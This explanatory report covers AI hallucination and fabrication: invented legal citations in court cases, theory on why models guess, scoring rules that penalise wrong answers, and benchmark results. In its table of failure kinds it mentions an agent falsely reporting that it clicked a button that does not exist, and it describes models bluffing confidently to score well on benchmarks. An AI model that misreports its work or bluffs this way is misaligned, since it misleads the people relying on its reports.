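# Errors and Fabrications by Generative AI: The Harms They Cause and How They Are Documented

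## What counts as an error, a fabrication and a harm

Generative AI systems, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. For example, an Arkansas attorney preparing a response for her state's supreme court asked Microsoft's Copilot for case law, statutes and supporting citations. She then cited cases, some of which the court could not find in any legal record, and has since resigned, according to KTLO's *AR Attorney resigns after AI citations found in court filing* (2026).

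An invented citation of this sort can look correct, with two party names, a volume number, a page and a year in the right order. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Legal citations share a layout that appears many times in the training text, so the model reproduces it easily. But whether two particular parties ever met in court is a one-off fact that does not follow from any pattern. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards institute, notes that this kind of prediction can produce accurate and consistent text, but also text that is inaccurate or contradicts itself. A correctly formatted citation from a model shows only that the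 format is common, whereas a human writer who gets the format right has usually opened a law report.

### The basic terms

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a generative system presents as fact. A fabrication is a hallucination in which the system invents something, such as a court case, a paper, a quotation or a software function. A wrong date for a real battle is a hallucination but not a fabrication.

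A confident error is a wrong answer given without any sign of uncertainty, and abstention is declining to answer or answering "I don't know". In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. All three answers were confident errors, even though the prompt had invited the model to abstain. However, a model that abstained on every question would be useless, even though it would make no errors.

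Calibration is the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. More generally, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every level $p$. Such a system may still be wrong often, but its confidence indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong.

Grounding means giving a model documents or search results to base its answer on, but the answer may still contradict them. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model receives an encyclopedia entry on Freedonia, the fictional country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film. The entry states that Freedonia has no real capital, but the model answers that the capital is "Freedstadt", on the eastern coast.

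Researchers do not define "hallucination" consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. The sample is small, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The distinction matters because readers can tell from "I'm not sure, maybe 1987" that the date may be wrong, while a flat "1987" gives no sign of doubt. A score that combines the two hides how often the second, more dangerous kind of error occurs. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a still wider definition, which includes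 logical contradictions and content with no reliable basis.

Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". "Confabulation" is the clinical term for false accounts that people produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) argues that "hallucination", which means a false perception, suggests that a language model has sensory experience. It adds that the word may stigmatise people with mental illness, and that "confabulation" makes it clearer that no malice is involved. NIST uses "confabulation" as its official term and records the complaint that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software.

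The same complaint applies to the replacement term, "confabulation", which also comes from psychiatry, as *Confabulation* acknowledges. The term has also picked up narrower meanings. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, applies it to fluent and coherent text with subtle inaccuracies. Kim and colleagues use it only for confident errors that persist however the question is rephrased, and they call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion". Some philosophers propose the blunter term "bullshit", but "hallucination" is now too well established to be replaced.

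### Errors against the text and errors against the world

The oldest distinction in the field is between intrinsic errors, which contradict the text the user supplied, and extrinsic errors, which contradict facts about the world. Liu and colleagues give an example of an intrinsic error. A news article reports that a company earned \$2.1 billion in a quarter and missed analysts' expectations of \$2.3 billion, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded expectations. A reader can spot the mistake from the article alone. If a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami, the error is extrinsic, and the reader needs an outside source to learn that the winner was Jon Fosse.

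A sentence can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Someone who asked for a summary of the text has reason to object, while someone who asked for the history of Google does not.

The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed, so the label can refer to an uncheckable claim in one paper and a false one in another. Liu and colleagues recount that earlier surveys used it for a statement that the source could not verify and that might well be true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer usage, in which an extrinsic hallucination lacks support in the material that the model should have encountered during training. Kalai and colleagues apply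 the term to contradictions of either the training data or external reality.

Liu and colleagues try to bring order by making every test declare three things: a reference world $W$, which fixes what counts as true; a view $V$, which fixes how much of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy $P$, which fixes which source wins when two disagree. An evaluator then splits the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ into its separate claims, the set $C(y)$, and marks each claim $c$ as true, false or unknown. The answer is a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

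$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

The answer 1998 in the Google example is a hallucination if the policy gives the document priority over real-world facts, but correct if the facts take priority. The scheme also explains why readers learn little from a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" unless they know the three choices behind the figure.

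For readers, its weakness is how it treats unknown claims. The constructed Freedonia answer also gives the country two million inhabitants, and Liu and colleagues mark that claim "unknown", so it does not count. But readers cannot tell an unsupported figure stated as fact from a supported one. That is a good reason to keep "unsupported" in the everyday definition, even if it makes scoring messier.

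### The kinds of failure

How a reader could catch an error depends largely on its form. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney who had been dishonest about citing four cases that AI had invented. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) lists neglect of clients and false statements to courts among the other grounds. The city she was suing pointed out that the four cases did not exist. The court also objected to her use of seven real cases. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that these cases lacked the quotations she attributed to them or did not support the points she cited them for. Reports of the case do not make clear whether AI produced those errors too.

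A database search exposes an invented case in a minute, but detecting a misquotation of a real case requires reading the case. In *2026 Ohio 965* (2026), another Ohio decision, AI tools at a law firm had generated inflammatory remarks and attributed them to a prosecutor. The trial and its transcript were real, so the judges had to compare the remarks with the transcript to establish that the prosecutor had never made them.

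| Kind of failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | "Mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration" (*ReFACT*) | A textbook |
| Invented source | Four nonexistent cases in a brief against Cleveland (Court News Ohio) | A search for the source |
| Misreported real source | Remarks by a prosecutor that the transcript does not contain (*2026 Ohio 965*) | Reading the source |
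| Faulty reasoning | Asked for the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, a model answers 2 or 3 in ten trials (Kalai and colleagues) | Working it through |
| Inconsistency between runs | Three different birthdays for one person in three attempts (Kalai and colleagues) | Asking again |
| False report of work done | An agent claims to have clicked a "Submit" button on a page that has none (Liu and colleagues) | The page itself, or a log |
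| Invented content in transcripts, images or video | A generated video gives Scotland's single-track Glenfinnan Viaduct a second railway track | The recording or the place |

The rows overlap. The birthdays are both false and inconsistent, and Kalai and colleagues class the miscounted Ds as an intrinsic error because the prompt contains the word. Asking again can reveal an error, since answers that vary cannot all be right, but it misses errors that the model repeats every time. On the last row, NIST points out that users often want invention in images, audio and video. It becomes a failure when someone takes the output as a record of what happened, as with a transcript that includes a sentence nobody spoke.

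An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps, such as filling in a web form) can fail without hallucinating. Liu and colleagues distinguish between an agent that is wrong about what is on the page, one that understands the page but picks a bad action, and one that understands the page but ignores its instructions. A user whose payment fails will not care much which of these happened, but the difference matters to engineers because better information can help with the first problem and may do nothing for the other two.

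### From error to harm

All these categories classify text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire on how reliable people find a model, observes that they leave out the reader, so a hedged falsehood that the user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. Harm requires a wrong output, then a person or system that relies on it, and then a consequence.

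*From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), in National Law Review, describes a New York trademark dispute that involved a wrong output, reliance on it and a consequence. The wrong output was in a defence lawyer's brief, where the judge found that 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. By his own account, the lawyer relied on three rounds of AI review and never personally checked the citations. As a consequence, the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026 and ordered him to pay \$38,877.59 in fees and costs that October.

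Most of the harm came from the middle step, the lawyer's failure to check the citations. After the court questioned his first brief, he filed a response with another false citation and then a proposed reply with another nonexistent case, and the judge based the default judgment on his bad faith in refusing to verify. If he had looked up the sixty cases before filing, he would have caught the fourteen errors in an afternoon. Overreliance means acting on a system's output without the checking that its error rate calls for. It differs from misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose, though a lawyer who keeps filing unchecked citations after a warning comes close to it. The informal label "AI stupidity", for harm that stems from a system's incompetence and nobody's intent, fits the system's errors in this case better than the lawyer's failure to check them.

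The most visible harm falls on users, such as the suspended and sanctioned lawyers, but they at least chose to use the tool. The New York client and the Ohio prosecutor were third parties to the exchanges between lawyer and chatbot, and a less careful court might have misjudged the prosecutor over words he or she never spoke. Defamation can also harm third parties. A Georgia radio host sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT produced a summary of a lawsuit that wrongly described him as accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a judge ruled for the company, finding that he had not shown negligence or actual malice; a false and damaging output was not enough without one of these.

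Fabrications can also harm institutions that many people share. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years over submissions that cited nonexistent cases and attributed invented paragraphs to real judgments. According to UA.News' *The ECHR has barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants*, checking the submissions took up a significant amount of the court's time. That left less time for other applicants. Fabrications can similarly harm the scientific literature, because a reference to a nonexistent paper can mislead anyone who copies it.

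NIST judged in 2024 that the scale and impact of such errors were difficult to estimate. Part of the difficulty is that each step requires its own kind of evidence. Theory can explain why a model that has learned in a certain way must err, but it cannot show that anyone is harmed. Error rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and from audits, in which researchers put questions to a public product or inspect published documents and grade what they find. Those rates hold for the questions and documents that the researchers chose. Researchers use experiments and surveys to study users' reliance on AI output.

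Consequences appear in court records, publication records and incident reports. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did. These records can prove that a harm occurred and often how, but they usually lack a denominator, the total number of uses, filings or papers out of which the errors came. If fourteen of the sixty cases cited in a brief are invented, that gives a rate for that brief. Calculating a rate for the legal profession would also require counting the briefs that lawyers wrote with AI and got right.

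## Theory: why language models give confident wrong answers

Developers train a large language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token and produces what researchers call a base model. Post-training adjusts that model so that it follows instructions and, ideally, stops making things up. In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argued that pretraining produces errors because many facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. They also argued that post-training fails to remove all these errors because the tests that developers rely on reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, refined the argument and added an experiment with four commercial models.

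### Why a base model makes errors

Language models repeat mistakes from their training data, but the theory assumes that every training text is true, so any remaining errors must have another cause. The proof must still account for models that never err, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that recites training documents at random. Both fail at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of text in general, including text outside the training sample.

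Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the task of producing valid text with that of judging whether a given text is valid. Producing valid text is at least as hard, roughly because it requires judging whether each candidate sentence is valid. So if a model's probabilities distinguish poorly between valid and invalid text, the model will also generate invalid text.

To make this exact, take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into the valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and the errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Let $p$ be the distribution that the training texts come from, which contains no errors, and let $\hat{p}$ be the distribution that the model has learned. The judging test draws half its items from $p$ and half at random from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can take the test: it accepts a text $x$ if $\hat{p}(x)$ is greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. Corollary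 1 of the preprint then states:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, $\hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. Their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
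- $\delta$ is $|\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of texts that the model accepts. It is the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution, which makes it a weak measure of miscalibration.

The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. First, the model can accept an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model accepts it only if it generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Second, the model can reject valid texts because it gives them too little probability. If those texts have a total probability of 30% in the training distribution, then about 30% of a calibrated model's output, give or take $\delta$, also consists of texts that it would reject.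 At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output can be rejected texts that are valid, since there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts and each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model whose training data did not include this person's birthday spreads its probability evenly, giving each date 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. The model accepts nothing, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$ and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.7%.

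The theory is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training texts. If the model generated the accepted texts too often or too rarely as a group, multiplying all their probabilities by a single factor would reduce the loss. Once the model is at a minimum, this adjustment can't reduce the loss any further. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the pretrained model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

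### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that the training text repeats constantly. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't seen from a person's name or job. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

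Facts that appear only once in the training data matter, even though a model could memorise them, because they help estimate how many facts it never saw. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used it to estimate how much of a population a sample had missed. If a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays and 200 of them concern people who come up only once, the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is about 20%. For that person, the base model has learned only that a date usually follows "was born on".

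The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \frac{2}{m},$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration. The term with $N$ is then 1.5% and the term with $m$ 0.5%, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of 18%. With only a million examples, the formula guarantees less than 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in general.

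Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the proof already allows for them. A base model declines to answer about as often as people in the text do, whether or not it has learned the fact.

The singleton rate explains wrong birthdays better than it explains invented references. Publishers and authors promote their work, so a paper tends to appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. Few papers should be singletons, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the model itself is the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The best-known part of the theory therefore leaves one of the most harmful kinds of fabrication largely unexplained, although this does not contradict the bound, which is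 only a minimum.

A poor model can produce errors even when the data contain a clear pattern. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of". It must therefore give the same mixture of "her mind" and "his mind" for both, so it is wrong half the time on average. Modern models use far more context, but they process text as tokens, which contributes to their errors in counting letters. A question that resembles a familiar one, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, may also mislead them. Lamba and colleagues add that errors can arise when a model generates its answer, from causes such as an ambiguous prompt or the way the system picks each token, and that these causes can compound gaps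 in the data.

### Why the errors survive later training

The chatbots people use still guess after post-training. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included a request for context or an admission of ignorance.

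One explanation is that most benchmarks work like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. A model with a probability $q$ of being right therefore scores $q$ points on average if it guesses and none if it abstains. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, where $q$ is 1/365, has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses when it is unsure will therefore outscore, on average, a model with the same knowledge that abstains.

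On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy. Such rankings are the norm. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that an abstention may still score below a passable answer containing a hallucination.

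The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less certain that these scores are the reason hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and final models, so adding hallucination tests changes little while the main tests reward bluffing. That is plausible, but they only inspected scoring rules and did not compare companies that followed different ones. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, so developers evidently sometimes resist the incentive.

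### Penalties that the model knows about

The proposed remedy is to change the main benchmarks so that they penalise wrong answers and announce the penalty in the question. The instructions give a confidence threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $q$ then scores on average

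$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $q$ is above $t$. Below that point, abstaining is the better choice. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence, assuming that the model is calibrated.

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
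| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the cost at 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The American SAT used to have them, and India's engineering entrance exam has used them too. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. Otherwise, a model that tends to abstain does better when the penalty is high and one that tends to guess does better when it is low, so no imperfect model is best in general. When the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust how readily it answers, as a student does.

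Their experiment tested whether this would change which techniques look worth adopting. They tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary grading: plain | Accuracy, ordinary grading: with check | Score, announced penalty of 1: plain | Score, announced penalty of 1: with check |
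|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the check reduced errors but also lowered every model's score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. With an announced penalty of one point per error, the same check raised every score. Announcing the penalty also helped GPT-5 without the check. When graders deducted a point per error, it scored 0.05 if the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 if it did.

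But the models adjusted too little. At penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. Kalai and colleagues read this as strong overconfidence. They also concede that ordinary users rarely state a threshold. A nurse asking about a dose will not specify a nine-point penalty for errors, so a model that is careful only when told the penalty would not help her much.

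### Are hallucinations inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to prove that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. They treat a language model as a computable function from questions to answers and the truth as another such function, and they count every mismatch as a hallucination. They show that no model can learn all computable functions, so any model that people use as a general problem solver will get some answers wrong.

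The standard proof of such results is a diagonal argument. It pairs the first model in a list of all possible models with question 1, the second with question 2, and so on. It then defines a "truth" whose answer to each question differs from the answer given by the model paired with that question, so every model disagrees with this truth on at least one question. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that a model cannot rid itself of hallucinations by internal means such as step-by-step reasoning, and so needs outside help from retrieval systems and people.

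A result this general is of little practical use to a user. The theorem holds if a model fails on just one question in an infinite list, and that question may be one nobody would ever ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. The result also depends on how hallucination is defined. If any mismatch with the truth counts, then "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever an answer exists. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know". This system never states anything false, but under the stricter definition it hallucinates every time it says "I don't know" to a question that has an answer.

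Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), is harder to dismiss because it concerns rates. It showed that a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate of the "missing mass", the probability of drawing a true statement that is not in the training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined the assumptions behind that result. One is that facts are sparse, meaning that at most $K$ statements are true, a tiny fraction of those a model could make. Another, called "regular facts", is that nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are true, so all are equally likely to be true.

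With only these two assumptions, the 2024 guarantee weakened as the training data grew, which left open the hope that enough data would remove hallucinations altogether. Kalai and Vempala closed that gap by adding a third assumption, that unseen statements also have equal expected probabilities. Das and Srivastava manage without it. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they prove that innovation nearly always brings hallucination with it. Write $g(U)$ for the probability that the model gives to unseen statements, $g(H)$ for its hallucination rate and $|U|$ for the number of unseen statements. Then, with a probability of at least $1 - K/|U|$,

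$$g(H) \;\geq\; \frac{g(U)}{K+1}.$$

If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it lands on false ones, because at most $K$ are true. If it concentrates its probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false, because the model had no basis for choosing it. In this framework, therefore, even an uncalibrated model has to stop innovating, and repeat only statements from its training data, to avoid hallucination.

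For much of what people ask, the "regular facts" assumption is too strong. It suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce "4,718 + 2,305 = 7,023" without ever having seen that sum. The framework also counts a true statement as a hallucination if it could never appear in the source of the training data. Das and Srivastava tested how well the link between innovation and hallucination holds when the assumptions fail, but only with very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Their human and AI judges decided only whether each generated text could pass as a review. In that setting, innovation and "hallucination" rose closely together. They say it is unclear whether this holds for modern language models, and that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination without ending innovation.

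Under Corollary 1, a model can avoid errors by abstaining. A model that always answers "I don't know" about the person with the unknown birthday never errs. But if the training distribution always gives the date, the model is as badly calibrated as it could be, because it puts all its probability on a reply that the distribution never contains. $\delta$ is then 1, and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they repeat in OpenAI's summary of the preprint that a model can always abstain when it is uncertain.

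Some models already abstain well on narrow tasks. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and told them that they could answer "NA". About a third of all replies still assigned the invented species to a knowledge group. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the small model GPT-5-nano, which did slightly better than the full GPT-5, to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score on this part of the test, so this part does not measure usefulness. But the wide spread between models is evidence against the idea that hallucination is a fixed property of the technology.

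### Evidence from inside the models

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of what it knows. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research that found such signals in models' answers to questions about their own knowledge and in their internal activity. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses such a signal. The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and found that the model declines by default. Features for "can't answer" become active when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names switch them off.

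When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the refusal and the model answered basketball. When they asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, it declined to answer. They then suppressed the refusal by intervening in the model's internal activity, and the model said that Batkin played chess. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because changing the mechanism changed the answer.

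The same mechanism can misfire without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model lacked information about his papers. Recognising an author or a court is much easier than recalling exactly what they published, so this may help explain invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly.

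Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had reported similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). By strengthening or weakening these features, they could make a model refuse questions about well-known people and films or invent details about nonexistent ones. They found the features in the base model, but the same features also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training uses a signal that pretraining has already produced. Both studies used small models and simple questions about named things. Anthropic's researchers also reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the mechanism may be one of several.

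### Why search helps only in part

Grounding helps with facts that are rare in the training data, the problem that the singleton rate measures. A fact that appeared once in training, or never, may be easy to find on the web, and a model given the right page does not have to guess. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of them searched the web, and none gave the correct title or year, which a library catalogue would have supplied. Several studies cited in the preprint found that search and retrieval reduce hallucinations.

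Search tools do not end confident wrong answers, partly because search sometimes finds nothing. Many people's birthdays are not online, and some questions have no answer. The model must then either guess or say it does not know, and right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess. The proof of this does not depend on how a model works, so it also covers models with search. Search also does little to prevent mistakes unrelated to missing facts, such as miscalculations. And a model can still misreport a document it has retrieved, as in the Freedonia example.

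Nobody can use these theorems to calculate how often a particular chatbot errs. Commercial developers rarely release their training data, so outsiders cannot count the singletons. The bounds also assume that questions resemble the training data, and they apply to calibrated base models, whereas the public uses products altered by post-training and search. Measuring a product's error rate requires a test such as the AA-Omniscience benchmark. The theorems also give every error equal weight, so a wrong expansion of "PGGB" counts the same as a wrong load limit for an elevator, though only the wrong load limit could injure anyone.

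## Benchmarks of factual accuracy and fabrication

A factual benchmark needs questions, an answer key, a grader that compares each answer with the key, and a rule for replies such as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual rule rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chose a different rule for AA-Omniscience, which it released in November 2025 and revised as v1.1 in October 2026. A model loses a point for each wrong answer but none for declining to answer.

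### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build the original set of 6,000 questions for *AA-Omniscience*. The model drafted questions from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, on 42 topics in fields including business, health, law and software engineering. It then rewrote or discarded the weak ones. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the final version specifies the court and the year. GPT-5 dropped a question about the latest modification date of the Python 3.13 documentation because the answer depends on one web page, not on knowledge of Python. Every remaining question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The researchers also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard.

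The model answers from memory, without a search tool or documents. Its instructions are to give only the answer, with a note that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second language model then grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The reply "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

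A hedged guess also counts as no attempt. In an example from the grader's instructions, a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the model gets neither credit nor a penalty.

If a model gives $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers and abstains $a$ times, its three scores are:

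$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. Its penalty for wrong answers builds on a suggestion in OpenAI's 2024 paper on SimpleQA.

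### Why the most accurate model misleads more often

In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 68%, but a net score of only 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Readers can calculate how often each model was wrong from these four figures.

For Fable, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score, or 68 − 46 = 22%. It failed to get 32% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. For Carbon, write $A$ for accuracy, $N$ for the net score divided by 100 and $H$ for the hallucination rate. Wrong answers make up $H(1-A)$ of the total, so $N = A - H(1-A)$, which gives

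$$A = \frac{N+H}{1+H} = \frac{0.54+0.11}{1.11} \approx 0.59.$$

Carbon's share of wrong answers is then 0.11 × 0.41, or about 5%.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 (published) | 59 (calculated) |
| Wrong | 22 (calculated) | 5 (calculated) |
| Partially right or no answer | 10 (calculated) | 37 (calculated) |
| Hallucination rate | 69% (calculated) | 11% (published) |

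(Carbon's answers add up to 101 because of rounding. Rounding in the published figures also means that Fable's hallucination rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.)

The same arithmetic gives a hallucination rate of 49% for an older model, Claude 4.1 Opus, which had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8 on the original version of the test. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported a similar rate of 48%.

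On the same 100 questions, Fable would give about nine more right answers than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Leaving aside partial answers, roughly one in four of Fable's answers is wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's. A user who can't tell which of Fable's answers are wrong would be better off with Carbon.

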